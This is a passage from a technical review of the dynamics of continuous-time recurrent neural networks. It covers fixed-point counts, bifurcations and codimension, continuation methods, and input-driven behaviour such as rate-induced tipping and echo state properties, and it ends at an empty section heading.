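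When the number of fixed points is exponentially large, the average can mislead because a few unusual networks may dominate it. Lacroix-A-Chez-Toine, Le Doussal and Ros (2026), in *Typical number and stability of equilibria in large non-reciprocal complex systems*, calculated the typical number for a more abstract model, in which a random force field replaces the weights and S-shaped functions. The average and typical numbers agree only when interactions are fully non-reciprocal, meaning that the force field has no component that comes from an energy landscape. Otherwise typical systems have exponentially fewer fixed points than the average. For 100 dimensions, their formulas give an average of about 16,000 and a typical number of about 1,600 when the field is half reciprocal and its strength parameter is twice the critical value, ignoring slower-growing factors. Stubenrauch and colleagues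 also calculated an average, but their numerical results suggest that it is close to the typical number in the neural model.

The evidence is mixed on how much fixed points would reveal about the motion if they do become this numerous. Stubenrauch and colleagues found that the fixed points lie on a thin shell nearer the origin than the shell that contains the trajectories. Even so, predicting the network's velocity from the nearest fixed point and its Jacobian gave a correlation of about 0.5 with the true velocity. *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (Yang, La Camera and Mongillo, 2025) reports that in a different model, with mostly inhibitory weights and outputs that never saturate, the fixed points cluster in a small region that contains the chaotic attractor.

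Exponentially many fixed points can also exist without chaos. Stubenrauch and colleagues found this when each neuron receives a sufficiently strong constant random input. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) reports the same for networks with gates, which are extra variables that control how quickly neurons change and how strongly they affect others. As one gating parameter increases, exponentially many unstable fixed points appear, at first without changing the dynamics. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) describes the standard model with a differently shaped output function. In one setting, the fixed points appear at g ≈ 0.8655 and chaos at g ≈ 0.8662. The zero state is still stable at both values, so once chaos appears, the activity either dies out or becomes chaotic, depending on where it starts.

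Fournier and Urbani (2026), in *High-dimensional random dynamical systems*, conclude from earlier tests on abstract random systems that typical fixed points do not seem to indicate the properties of the dynamics. They also write that it is usually unclear how to apply the standard tools of dynamical systems to high-dimensional chaos. Their method tracks statistics of the whole population of variables, which become predictable when the population is large. It gives precise answers about a random ensemble but cannot identify what a particular neuron in a particular agent does.

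### How hard is it to find every fixed point?

A CTRNN always has at least one fixed point, a state y that satisfies y = F(y), where F adds up the weighted outputs and the input. F is continuous, and because the outputs lie between 0 and 1, it maps some box of states into itself. Brouwer's theorem then guarantees a solution. It is harder to find that fixed point, find all the others and work out which starting states lead where. Computer scientists have proved how hard some versions of these problems are, with each proof covering a specific kind of network.

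- **Finding one stable state.** Yannakakis (2008), in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes*, surveys results on networks whose neurons are either on or off and whose connections are symmetric. These networks always have a stable state, and one can reach it by repeatedly switching any neuron that disagrees with its total input. For some networks, this takes exponentially many steps from most starting states. Finding any stable state is PLS-complete, which means that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of local optimisation problems for which nobody knows one. Finding a stable state that the switching process can reach from a given start is PSPACE-complete, a class that computer scientists believe to be much harder.
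- **Counting.** *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks* (2012) covers networks in which each member takes one of two actions depending on how many of its neighbours do. Counting the fixed points is #P-complete, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check.
- **Knowing only the signs of the connections.** *Complexity of fixed point counting problems in Boolean Networks* (2020) deals with on-off networks for which the analyst knows who influences whom, and with what sign, but not the exact rules. For any fixed number k of two or more, deciding whether such a wiring diagram allows k fixed points is NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.
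- **Following trajectories.** Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, examine whether any state in one region ever leads to another region, which is close to asking about basins. Their networks apply the same piecewise-linear function, built from layers at most four neurons wide, over and over to a state of four numbers. The problem is NP-complete if the step limit is short (polynomial in the size of the problem), and undecidable if there is no limit, so that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

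None of these theorems covers finding or counting the fixed points of a CTRNN, which has continuous time and logistic outputs. The results for on-off networks make it reasonable to suspect that these problems are also hard in the worst case, but they do not prove it. The result of Bournez and colleagues also complicates the idea that the number of state dimensions makes analysis difficult. Their networks have only four, although each update may pass through many layers. The dynamics are hard to predict because the network can store a computer's entire memory in the digits of two state variables. This storage requires exact arithmetic, so noise in an agent's sensors or neurons would destroy it.

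Finding a network's fixed points can take far less computation if its weight matrix has low rank. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) considers networks with piecewise-linear outputs. The direct method solves a set of equations for every combination of linear pieces, so 100 neurons with two pieces each require 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sets. But if the weight matrix has rank R, the input that neurons receive from one another is a mixture of only R quantities. For a fixed R, the number of sets then grows no faster than nᴿ, where n is the number of neurons. This is about 10,000 for 100 neurons and a rank of two, and the procedure still finds every fixed point.

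### Evolved networks are neither random nor worst cases

These results do not establish that a large evolved network must have an unmanageable number of fixed points. A worst-case theorem shows that some networks of a certain kind are hard, but all the networks that anyone actually evolves could still be easy. The random-network results describe typical networks with independently drawn weights, and evolved networks may differ from these because evolution selects them for what they do.

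The three-neuron feeding circuit stores its memory in two stable fixed points. A large random network of the standard type has one stable fixed point below the transition and none above it, so it could not store a memory this way. Selection for memory therefore favours networks very unlike typical random ones. The formulas also apply to the limit of very large n, so there is no reason to trust them for the five interneurons that matter in Beer's agent.

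Departures from randomness can have large effects. Sherf, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity and dynamics of partially symmetric random neural networks*, let the weight from neuron i to neuron j correlate with the weight from j to i. By their calculation, negative correlation greatly increases the number of fixed points and positive correlation reduces it. They use the same approximation at the origin as Wainrib and Touboul, so the sizes of these effects are doubtful. In their simulations of 2,000 neurons, which do not depend on the approximation, activity becomes less chaotic as the correlation rises from about −0.7 towards 1. Activity also becomes less chaotic as the correlation falls below −0.7, even though the calculated number of fixed points keeps rising.

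Evolved networks could still have many fixed points in parts of the state space that the agent never visits. One could test this by evolving networks of increasing size on one task, holding the input constant, and counting the fixed points. Shuffling each network's weights and counting again would separate the effect of selection from the effect of size. None of the studies above did this, though it looks feasible for networks of moderate size because Yang and colleagues searched extensively for fixed points in networks of up to 200 neurons.

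Such a search runs a root-finding program from many random starting states and stops when it rarely finds new fixed points. It can miss fixed points that the program rarely reaches. With the feeding circuit's three neurons, a reader can be fairly sure the list is complete. With fifty densely connected neurons, an analyst can usually show that certain fixed points exist and what they do, but seldom that there are no others.

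## Why do parameters and high-codimension bifurcations defeat the bifurcation diagram?

A phase portrait describes a network at one setting of its weights, biases, time constants and inputs. A bifurcation diagram covers many settings, so it needs an axis for every number that can vary. A fully connected CTRNN with n neurons has n² weights, n biases and n time constants, or n² + 2n parameters. Constant inputs add no parameters, because each one acts like a change in its neuron's bias.

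| Neurons | Parameters | Pairs of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 28 |
| 3 | 15 | 105 |
| 4 | 24 | 276 |
| 14 | 224 | 24,976 |

The number of state dimensions grows linearly with the number of neurons, but the number of parameters grows roughly quadratically. Sampling the parameter space is already a poor method for two neurons, since ten values of each of the eight parameters give 100 million phase portraits. In 1995 Beer still gave a fairly complete account of one- and two-neuron circuits by calculating where the bifurcations lie instead of searching for them, but he had only a few specific results for larger networks.

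Someone who wants a picture has to vary two parameters and hold the rest fixed. With fourteen neurons there are 24,976 ways to choose the two, and each picture is valid only for the chosen values of the other 222. (Beer's circle-catching agent has fewer than 224 parameters, because many of the possible connections are missing and its two halves share their values.)

### What codimension measures

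The codimension of an object is the dimension of the space minus the dimension of the object. In a space of three parameters, a surface has codimension one, a curve has codimension two, and a point has codimension three. Codimension is also the number of independent conditions that a point must meet to lie on the object, because each condition removes one dimension.

In a three-dimensional parameter space, codimension-one bifurcations form surfaces and codimension-two bifurcations form curves. Changing one parameter moves a network along a line, which can easily cross a surface but will miss a curve unless someone aims it there. The network therefore typically meets only codimension-one bifurcations. Changing two parameters sweeps out a plane, which can meet a curve at isolated points. The same holds in higher dimensions. For example, in the 224-dimensional parameter space of a fourteen-neuron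 network, folds fill sets of 223 dimensions and codimension-two bifurcations fill sets of 222.

The single neuron that excites itself has a codimension-two point that is easy to calculate. With a self-weight w of 8, its folds lie at b ≈ −5.07 and b ≈ −2.93, where b is the bias and input added together. For other self-weights, the folds occur where the slope of the logistic function equals 1/w, which gives these values:

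| Self-weight w | Lower fold | Upper fold | Width of the range with two stable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −5.07 | −2.93 | 2.13 |
| 6 | −3.42 | −2.58 | 0.83 |
| 5 | −2.66 | −2.34 | 0.31 |
| 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

The two folds meet at a cusp at w = 4 and b = −2. In the (w, b) plane, two fold curves meet tangentially at this point, as *Cusp bifurcation* (Guckenheimer and Kuznetsov, 2007) describes, and the neuron has three fixed points in the wedge between them.

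The neuron can also switch states without a jump if its parameters follow a path around the cusp. For example, a neuron may start in its low state at w = 8 and b = −4. If we lower w to 3, raise b to −1, raise w back to 8 and then return b to −4, the neuron ends in its high state without having jumped. A diagram with b as its only axis would hide this path and suggest that the neuron must always jump.

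### The standard list

Local bifurcations are those an analyst can detect from the Jacobian and higher derivatives at a fixed point. Only two of codimension one and five of codimension two are generic, meaning that they occur without any special coincidence in the equations. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Codimension-two bifurcations* defines these five by the eigenvalues that reach the boundary between stability and instability. It also gives the number of dimensions in which the essential motion of each takes place, which is the least number of neurons it needs.

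| Bifurcation | Condition at the fixed point | Codimension | Least neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saddle-node (fold) | One eigenvalue is zero | 1 | 1 |
| Hopf | Two eigenvalues are ±iω | 1 | 2 |
| Cusp | One eigenvalue is zero, and the quadratic term that makes an ordinary fold vanishes | 2 | 1 |
| Bogdanov–Takens | Two eigenvalues are zero | 2 | 2 |
| Generalized Hopf (Bautin) | Two eigenvalues are ±iω, and the number whose sign decides whether the new cycle is stable is zero | 2 | 2 |
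| Zero-Hopf (fold-Hopf) | One eigenvalue is zero and two are ±iω | 2 | 3 |
| Hopf-Hopf (double Hopf) | Two eigenvalues are ±iω₁ and two are ±iω₂ | 2 | 4 |

Larger networks can undergo more kinds of bifurcation. Each entry of a CTRNN's Jacobian contains its own weight, so a fully connected network can have any Jacobian, given suitable weights. A fourteen-neuron network can therefore have any combination of zero eigenvalues and imaginary pairs that uses at most fourteen eigenvalues. There are 63 such combinations, and only five of them have codimension one or two. The highest codimension is fourteen, which occurs when all fourteen eigenvalues are zero. This count excludes the cusp, the generalized Hopf and their more degenerate relatives, which depend on more than the eigenvalues.

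### Solving for slopes instead of inputs

At a bifurcation, a network is at a fixed point and the Jacobian there has an eigenvalue at a critical value. Solving for the inputs that satisfy both conditions is awkward because every neuron's state depends on all the others. Haschke and Steil (2004) separated the two conditions in *Input Space Bifurcation Manifolds of RNNs*.

Their networks update in steps instead of continuously. At each step, the outputs x become tanh(Wx + u), where W is the weight matrix, u is the list of external inputs and tanh is an S-shaped function between −1 and 1. The counterpart of the Hopf bifurcation in such a network is the Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. Fixed points can also undergo period doubling, after which the network alternates between two states. Haschke and Steil held the weights constant and asked which inputs produce each bifurcation:

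1. They took the slope of each neuron's S-shaped curve, ψᵢ, as the unknown. The Jacobian is the weight matrix with each row multiplied by a slope, so the bifurcation condition involves only the n slopes. For a fold in a three-neuron network the condition is linear in each slope, and choosing ψ₂ and ψ₃ gives ψ₁ by a formula. The solutions form a surface inside a cube.
2. They converted the slopes into outputs. At a fixed point ψᵢ = 1 − xᵢ², so xᵢ is either √(1 − ψᵢ) or −√(1 − ψᵢ).
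3. They calculated the inputs from the outputs, with u = tanh⁻¹(x) − Wx.

The complexity comes from converting slopes into outputs. An S-shaped curve has the same slope at two places, one on each side of its middle, so each slope corresponds to two possible outputs, and n slopes correspond to 2ⁿ combinations. A single surface in the space of slopes can therefore split into up to 2ⁿ branches in the space of inputs. This is why the self-exciting neuron has two folds. Three neurons can have up to eight branches, and fourteen can have up to 16,384.

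The branches join where a neuron is at the steepest point of its curve, because its two possible outputs coincide there, but they still have to be computed and drawn. If an analyst samples 100 values of each free slope, three neurons require 80,000 points in input space, four require 16 million and fourteen require about 10³⁰. Haschke and Steil concluded that computation and visualisation were "not feasible any more for n > 3". The limit on computation has moved since 2004, and a present-day computer can easily handle 16 million points. Drawing is still limited to three neurons, because with four the surfaces are three-dimensional and lie in a four-dimensional space.

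The simpler picture in the space of slopes is no substitute, because many different fixed points have the same slopes, and a point in that space therefore does not determine whether the network has one stable state or several coexisting ones. The method also covers only codimension-one bifurcations of fixed points. Haschke and Steil noted that bifurcations of cycles and global bifurcations, which involve trajectories far from any fixed point, had no analytical treatment of this kind.

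Haschke's earlier thesis, *Bifurcations in discrete-time neural networks* (2003), dealt with the growing number of branches by examining only selected slices of parameter space and specially wired networks. One such network is a cascade, in which one part drives another and receives nothing back. Haschke and Steil analysed a cascade of two oscillating neurons that drive a third, bistable one. Its diagram is easy to assemble from the diagrams of the two parts. The network oscillates when the first two inputs lie inside a tube, and the third input sets how strongly the third neuron oscillates. The growing numbers of branches and fixed points are therefore much less of an obstacle when a network can be divided into parts and analysed separately.

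### Two neurons, three neurons and part of four

Beer extended the calculation to continuous time and codimension two in a 2021 preprint, *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, published in a journal in 2022 as *Codimension-2 parameter space structure of continuous-time recurrent neural networks*. He wanted to replace the study of isolated special cases with general theories of neural circuits. He simplified the problem by setting every time constant to 1, which leaves 6 parameters for two neurons, 12 for three and 20 for four.

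With two neurons the conditions are short. Write ψ₁ and ψ₂ for the slopes of the logistic function at the fixed point. A fold requires

(w₁₁ψ₁ − 1)(w₂₂ψ₂ − 1) − w₁₂w₂₁ψ₁ψ₂ = 0

and a Hopf bifurcation requires

w₁₁ψ₁ + w₂₂ψ₂ = 2

with the left-hand side of the fold condition positive. The Hopf condition says that the two eigenvalues add up to zero. It already gives a useful rule. A logistic slope is never more than one quarter, so if both self-weights are positive they must add up to at least 8, or no choice of biases and inputs will produce a Hopf bifurcation.

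With more neurons, any two eigenvalues could be the ones that add up to zero, so the test has to cover every pair. It uses a second matrix, built from the Jacobian, whose eigenvalues are the sums of all pairs of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. If its determinant is zero, some pair adds up to zero. For n neurons this matrix has n(n − 1)/2 rows and columns, which is 6 for four neurons and 91 for fourteen. A computer can quickly evaluate a 91-by-91 determinant for given weights and slopes, but writing it out as a formula to solve for the slopes is much harder, because the formula can contain up to 91! products, a number with 141 digits. The determinant is also zero when two real eigenvalues cancel, such as +3 and −3, which is not a bifurcation, so each solution needs a further check.

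Beer derived conditions for all the generic types of bifurcation in a network of any size, but his worked examples have only one to four neurons. For four neurons he treated only the Hopf-Hopf bifurcation, the one type that cannot occur in a smaller circuit. In a network of n neurons, one set of slopes can still correspond to up to 2ⁿ sets of inputs. Going from a fairly complete account of two neurons to these examples took 26 years, though nobody was working on the problem full time.

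Even if the algebra were easy, two of the five codimension-two types, the zero-Hopf and Hopf-Hopf bifurcations, would remain difficult. Beer noted that their unfoldings, the maps of all the phase portraits that occur for parameter values close to the bifurcation, are not yet fully understood. The usual way to derive an unfolding is to simplify the equations near the fixed point and drop the small higher-order terms. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, this is safe for the cusp, generalized Hopf and Bogdanov–Takens bifurcations, but for the zero-Hopf and Hopf-Hopf the dropped terms affect the qualitative picture.

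After simplification, the equations for the zero-Hopf bifurcation have one variable along a line, one radius and one angle. The first two do not depend on the angle, so an analyst can study them in a plane, where chaos is impossible. The terms dropped in the simplification do depend on the angle, and restoring them brings back the third dimension, which makes chaos possible. The same happens in the Hopf-Hopf bifurcation, which has two radii and two angles. The zero-Hopf bifurcation first appears at three neurons and the Hopf-Hopf at four.

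### Following one curve at a time

Researchers now usually compute bifurcation diagrams by numerical continuation. The program starts from a known fixed point, changes a parameter slightly, predicts where the fixed point has moved, and corrects the prediction by using it as the initial guess when solving the fixed-point equations. Repeating this produces a curve of fixed points. At each step the program evaluates test quantities, such as the determinant of the Jacobian, and a change of sign shows it has passed a bifurcation.

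A continuation program can follow a bifurcation as parameters change. A fold must meet one condition beyond being a fixed point, so following a curve of folds takes two free parameters. Following a curve of codimension-two bifurcations takes three. *MATCONT* (Govaerts, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2019), the manual of a widely used continuation program, compares that program with two others. All three can follow codimension-one bifurcations of fixed points in two parameters, but only one can follow codimension-two bifurcations of fixed points in three.

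The number of state variables is a smaller problem than one might expect. *CL MATCONTL* (Bindel, Govaerts and colleagues, 2015) presents an extension for large systems that tracks only the few eigenvalues closest to causing a bifurcation. In a model of a chemical reaction with 1,000 variables, the program followed the fixed points through 167 steps in 9.1 seconds and found two folds and four branch points, where curves of fixed points cross. Following one of the folds in two parameters took another 30 seconds and revealed two cusps and a Bogdanov–Takens point. In a model of a fusion plasma with 147 variables, the program can trace Bogdanov–Takens points in three parameters and detect codimension-three points on the way. Each variable in the chemical model interacts with only a few neighbours, which speeds up the arithmetic, but a densely connected network of a few hundred neurons would still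 be manageable.

Continuation can therefore handle a large state dimension, one curve at a time, but not a large number of parameters. The folds of a fourteen-neuron network form 223-dimensional sets, and each run of the program traces a single curve through one of them. An analyst could vary any of 24,976 pairs of parameters, or 1,848,224 sets of three. A run also finds only what connects to its starting point, so it can miss a fold between two fixed points that nobody has located. According to *An Investigation of the Dynamical Transitions in Harmonically Driven Random Networks*, researchers have studied the bifurcations of such networks analytically for fewer than ten neurons, and extending that approach to hundreds would be very challenging.

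### Are high-codimension points too rare to matter?

In the 2021 preprint, Beer gave three reasons to study bifurcation points above codimension one or two, even though a network picked at random has no chance of sitting exactly on a codimension-five point and practically none of sitting on a fold.

Uncertainty about parameters is one reason high-codimension bifurcations can matter. If an analyst knows each parameter only to within a range, the possible networks fill a region of parameter space, which can contain high-codimension points even when a given network does not lie on one. This argument is strong for circuits of real nerve cells but weaker for an evolved network, whose parameters are all stored in a file.

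Symmetry can also lead a network straight to a bifurcation that it would otherwise miss. If b always equals −w/2 in the self-exciting neuron, the neuron's high and low states are mirror images, and raising w past 4 takes it exactly through the cusp, where its single resting state splits into three. This is a pitchfork bifurcation, and the neuron reaches it by changing one parameter even though the cusp has codimension two. Gross (2021), in *Not One, but Many Critical States*, explains that any small departure from the symmetry turns a pitchfork into an ordinary fold or into no bifurcation at all. He thinks exact symmetry is hard to justify in a brain. It is common in evolved agents, such as the circle-catching agent, because researchers often impose it to shorten the search.

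Beer's remaining reason seems the strongest. High-codimension points are organizing centres, where surfaces of lower codimension meet. The cusp affects even networks that are not at it, because it determines where the folds lie for every self-weight a little above 4. A single calculation at such a point can predict hysteresis, cycles or chaos nearby. The bifurcation diagram of the Chay–Cook model, which describes a nerve cell that fires in bursts, is a slice through the surroundings of a codimension-three point. But the points that would make a large network's diagram intelligible are also those whose conditions are longest and whose unfoldings are least understood.

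Gross goes further and suggests that the brain may sit at the threshold of many bifurcations at once. A system with tens to billions of parameters has enough of them for this to be possible, and he imagines changes in the connections between nerve cells moving the brain along such thresholds. This is a hypothesis, and he reports no measurement of such a state. The idea is hard to apply to networks like the feeding circuit, whose weights never change during the animal's lifetime.

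### Do the weights matter once evolution has finished?

A more practical objection is that an analyst usually wants to explain one finished network. Its weights, biases and time constants are fixed, and only its inputs vary, so the diagram needs one axis per input rather than one for each of the 224 parameters.

The objection is largely right about networks with few inputs, and it explains why Beer could draw a map for the circle-catcher. Haschke and Steil replied that restricting the diagram to a low-dimensional cross-section does not remove the complexity, because the bifurcation condition still involves the states of all the neurons.

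In the earlier pair of bistable neurons, the first inhibits the second with weight −3. Without that connection, the second neuron would have two folds as its b varies. With it, and with the first neuron's b held at −4, the second has two folds for each of the first's three fixed points. These six folds are at about −5.00, −3.57, −2.87, −2.13, −1.43 and 0.00. If thirteen such neurons sent connections to a fourteenth, varying the fourteenth's input alone could cross up to 2 × 3¹³ = 3,188,646 folds.

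Many of these folds would make no difference to an agent. In the two-neuron example, the folds at −3.57 and −1.43 occur while the first neuron is at its unstable point, so they create or destroy only unstable states. The analyst still has to find them before ruling them out. The figure of 3,188,646 is a maximum for a network chosen to be difficult. Haschke and Steil did not measure how many surfaces a typical cross-section meets, and the circle-catcher's map had few enough regions to read. A cross-section can always be drawn when there are only one or two inputs, but it is complete only if the analyst has found all the fixed points.

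Fixing the weights also restricts what an analyst can ask. When Beer cut a connection in the circle-catcher, he set one weight to zero and so studied a neighbouring network. An analyst also has to compare points in the full parameter space to find out whether a mutation would spoil the behaviour, or whether two successful agents work in the same way. During evolution or training the weights change and can cross bifurcations, which is the subject of *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*.

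Inputs can be treated as parameters only if they change slowly enough for the network always to reach an attractor. *Neurodynamics in the Sensorimotor Loop* makes this assumption when it adds the sensor signals to the biases as a first approximation. The circle-catching agent does not satisfy this assumption because its network lags behind its inputs.

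## What happens to a phase portrait when the input never stops changing?

Attractors and bifurcations describe what a system does under fixed rules, given unlimited time. But a behaving agent's changing sensor signals alter those rules from moment to moment, and its task may end before the network settles.

When the input keeps changing, the network is a non-autonomous system, meaning that the direction in which its state moves depends on the time as well as on the state. Two trajectories can pass through the same point at different times and then go different ways, so each point has no single arrow and one phase portrait can't describe the whole period. The network usually has no fixed points either, because a state at rest under one input starts to move under the next.

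The usual remedy is to draw a phase portrait for each successive input, holding that input fixed, and view the portraits in order. This is a reliable guide only when the network settles much faster than its input changes, which the circle-catcher's network did not. When the two speeds are similar, the sequence can wrongly predict the behavior of even one neuron.

### One neuron at two speeds

Take the self-exciting neuron from the first section, with time constant 1 and self-weight 8, and let b rise and fall:

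dy/dt = −y + 8s(y + b(t)), with b(t) = −4 + 1.5 sin(2πt/T)

The leak smooths a changing input before it reaches the logistic function, so b(t) is the bias plus the smoothed input. Over a cycle of length T, b moves between −5.5 and −2.5 and passes both folds, at −5.07 and −2.93. The frozen portrait contains only the upper state for about a quarter of the cycle and only the lower state for another quarter. The frozen portraits therefore predict that the neuron switches twice per cycle, whatever the value of T.

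With T = 1000, the prediction is right. About 126 time constants into the cycle, b passes −2.93 and the lower state vanishes. A neuron that began low crosses to the upper state roughly 20 time constants later. It stays there with any neuron that began high for more than 200 time constants, until their difference is too small for a computer to record. They then switch together, and every starting state ends in the same response.

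With T = 1 the prediction is wrong. The lower state disappears for only a quarter of a time constant in each cycle, and the neuron has barely begun to climb before that state returns. A neuron that starts low keeps oscillating between about 0.25 and 0.36, while one that starts high keeps oscillating between about 7.64 and 7.75. Two responses to the same input therefore coexist, and which one occurs depends on where the neuron started.

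Solving the equation step by step for other cycle lengths shows where the behaviour changes.

| Cycle length T | Time per cycle with no lower state | What happens to a neuron that begins low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | Never rises above 0.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | Rises to about 1.1 and falls back |
| 15 | 3.7 | Rises to about 1.7 and falls back |
| 20 | 5.0 | Crosses to the upper state |
| 1000 | 248 | Crosses to the upper state |

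The frames also give the wrong basins. At t = 0, b = −4 and the frozen portrait has its basin boundary at y = 4. With T = 1, the real boundary at t = 0 is at about 3.58, because b is about to rise. A neuron that starts at 3.8 is in the lower basin of the frozen portrait but ends up in the upper response.

Because this input repeats, we can recover an ordinary phase portrait by recording the state once per cycle, always at the same phase. The rule that takes each recorded state to the next never changes. When the cycle length T is 1, that rule has fixed points at about 0.25, 3.58 and 7.64, and the middle one is unstable. When T is 1000, it has one, at about 0.17. We can therefore treat T as a parameter, and a bifurcation occurs between T = 15 and T = 20. An agent's inputs seldom repeat, so we can rarely use this method on the networks that matter here.

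### Frozen portraits can mislead in both directions

At T = 1 the frozen portraits predict switches that do not happen. They can also miss extra responses. Ashwin and Ceni (2023), in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, point out that new attractors can appear when an input alternates between two values, even if the network has only one attractor under each of them. A simplified version of their construction uses two update rules for a single number x:

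- Rule A replaces x with tanh(2x) + 1. Repeated on its own, it takes every starting value to about 2.
- Rule B replaces x with tanh(2x − 2). Repeated on its own, it takes every starting value to about −1.

If we apply A and then B, the +1 and the −2 cancel, and the result is tanh(2 tanh(2x)), which has two stable fixed points, at about 0.96 and −0.96. Alternating the rules produces two responses, although each frozen portrait has only one attractor. If each rule instead runs for many steps before the other takes over, all starting values converge to the same trajectory.

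Ashwin and Ceni also proved a result that supports using frozen portraits. It applies when the input switches between finitely many values and every attractor under each value is a stable fixed point. If the input holds each value for long enough, the attractors and basins of the separate portraits give a lower bound on the number of responses. If, in addition, one of the values has a single fixed point that attracts everything, there is exactly one response. The holding time required depends on the network.

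A third kind of failure is rate-induced tipping, which Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011) describe in *Tipping points in open systems*, a study of sudden changes in climate. The system follows a stable state that moves as the input changes, and loses it because the state moves too fast. No bifurcation is necessary. Their simplest example has one variable x and an input λ that rises at a constant rate r:

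dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ, dλ/dt = r

where μ is a positive constant. For any frozen λ there is a stable state at x = −λ − √μ and an unstable one at x = −λ + √μ. The two are always 2√μ apart, so the frozen portraits never change in kind. To see what happens when λ moves, write z = x + λ. Then

dz/dt = z² − μ + r

and this equation has fixed points only if r is at most μ. Below that rate, x follows the moving stable state at a constant distance behind it. With r at three quarters of μ, for example, it lags by half of √μ. Above that rate there is nothing left to follow, and x runs away from every starting point. A bifurcation diagram with λ on its axis would show two parallel lines and no hint of danger.

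The single neuron cannot tip in this way, because while b stays between the folds, the lower stable state never rises above 1.17 and the unstable state never falls below that value. No change of b between the folds, however fast, can carry the neuron from the lower state past the unstable one. Ashwin and colleagues also found that tipping can occur in a system whose frozen portraits each have one attractor that draws in every starting state.

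To estimate a safe rate, Ashwin and colleagues replace the system near its moving stable state with a linear one. The system's lag behind that state is then roughly the state's speed divided by the rate at which disturbances die away. The system is safe if the lag stays below a "tipping radius", which is often the distance to the edge of the basin. An analyst can compute the speed and the decay rates for a large network from its Jacobian. The radius is harder to compute because it depends on the shape of the basin and the path of the input. Ashwin and colleagues found exact critical rates for a one-variable and a two-variable example under steady drift, but they had no simple way to turn the problem back into an ordinary bifurcation when the drift was unsteady.

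### Attractors for a moving target

If frozen portraits are unreliable, the theory needs an attractor that moves with the input. Unlike under fixed rules, a network's state under changing rules depends on when it started as well as how long it has run, so there are two ways to ask where trajectories end up. Forward attraction concerns where the network goes if it starts now and runs into the future. Pullback attraction keeps the present moment fixed and moves the start further and further into the past. The states the network can still be in now form the pullback attractor at the present moment, and this set usually changes over time.

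Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, use an example by Kloeden to show that the two can disagree. A state x between −1 and 1 changes at each step to

tanh(u·x / (1 + |x|))

where the input u is 1/1.5 at every step before time zero and 1.5 from then on. Before time zero each step pulls x closer to zero. A network that has run forever must therefore be at zero when the input changes, and it stays there, so zero is the pullback attractor at every moment. But after time zero the state zero repels, and a network that starts even slightly above or below it moves to about 0.41 or −0.41. The pullback attractor correctly describes where an infinitely old system would be, but it is a poor guide to where a real one will go.

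*Echoes of the Past* (2025) tries to sort out the different meanings of attraction. It treats the states that an input history produces as the attractor of a driven network, and matches two definitions of "forgetting the starting state" to forward and pullback attraction.

### One response or several?

Much of this theory comes from echo state networks, which are large recurrent networks with random, fixed connections. Training changes only the weights that read out the answer, which works only if the network's state depends on the input and not on the state it started in. Manjunath and Jaeger (2013), in *Echo State Property Linked to an Input*, define this requirement for one input sequence. An entire solution is a sequence of states, extending infinitely into the past and future, that obeys the network's equation for that input. The network has the echo state property for the input if there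 is exactly one entire solution. Kloeden's example meets this definition, even though almost every starting state moves away from the one solution.

For some networks, a short calculation proves that each input leads to a single response, whatever state the network starts in. If two copies of the self-exciting neuron with self-weight w receive the same b(t), the gap between them shrinks at a rate of at least 1 − w/4 whenever w is below 4, because the logistic slope never exceeds one quarter. With w = 3, the gap falls by a factor of e in at most four time constants, however b behaves. An echo state network with tanh outputs passes the corresponding test if the largest singular value of its weight matrix (the most the matrix can stretch any vector) is below one. A computer can check this for thousands of neurons, but a network that passes cannot remember anything by settling into one of two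 states, as the feeding circuit does.

Many researchers use a looser test, that the weight matrix's spectral radius, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below one. Yildiz, Jaeger and Kiebel, in *Re-Visiting the Echo State Property*, showed with worked examples that this is not enough. Gallicchio (2018), in *Chasing the Echo State Property*, objected that the usual conditions ignore the input, and proposed an index measured while the network is being driven. *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) still describes a spectral radius below one as necessary. An example from Ceni and colleagues shows that a network can have a single response to a particular input without meeting this condition. Their network is one neuron whose state x updates to tanh(1.01x + wu), where u is random between −1 and 1 and w sets the strength of the input. Its spectral radius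 is 1.01. Without input it has stable states at about 0.17 and −0.17, and very weak input (w = 0.0006) leaves two responses. With w = 0.01 there is only one, which jumps irregularly between the areas around the two old stable states. With w = 0.05 the single response wanders around zero.

Ceni and colleagues call the number of responses the echo index. They count an entire solution only if it attracts a neighbourhood of states at a speed that does not depend on when the network starts, and the counted solutions must together attract almost every starting state. Under this definition Kloeden's example has no echo index, because its one entire solution stops attracting. The index is also undefined when the responses are more complicated than single trajectories, such as when they are chaotic.

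The self-exciting neuron has echo index 2 at T = 1 and echo index 1 at T = 1000. Ceni and colleagues proved that if a network has several stable fixed points that attract steadily under a constant input, each becomes a separate response when the input varies slightly around that constant. They also proved that only one response remains, whatever the recurrent weights, if the input is large enough and no neuron's weighted inputs come close to cancelling, because such input pushes the neurons' outputs into the flat parts of their activation curves. Between these extremes, the index depends on details of the input.

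Ashwin and Ceni studied a network with two neurons and two input values. The network has two stable fixed points under the first value and one under the second. About 30 consecutive steps of the second value are enough to carry every state into the region of the single fixed point, so the network has only one response to an input that regularly contains longer runs of that value. With shorter runs, two responses can survive if the runs of the first value are long enough. They estimated the number of responses by starting the network from 50 states and counting the groups in which the states ended. After 100 steps the states had not yet collapsed into distinct groups, and a clear boundary between inputs with one response and inputs with two emerged only at around 2,000 steps.

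### How large a network can this handle?

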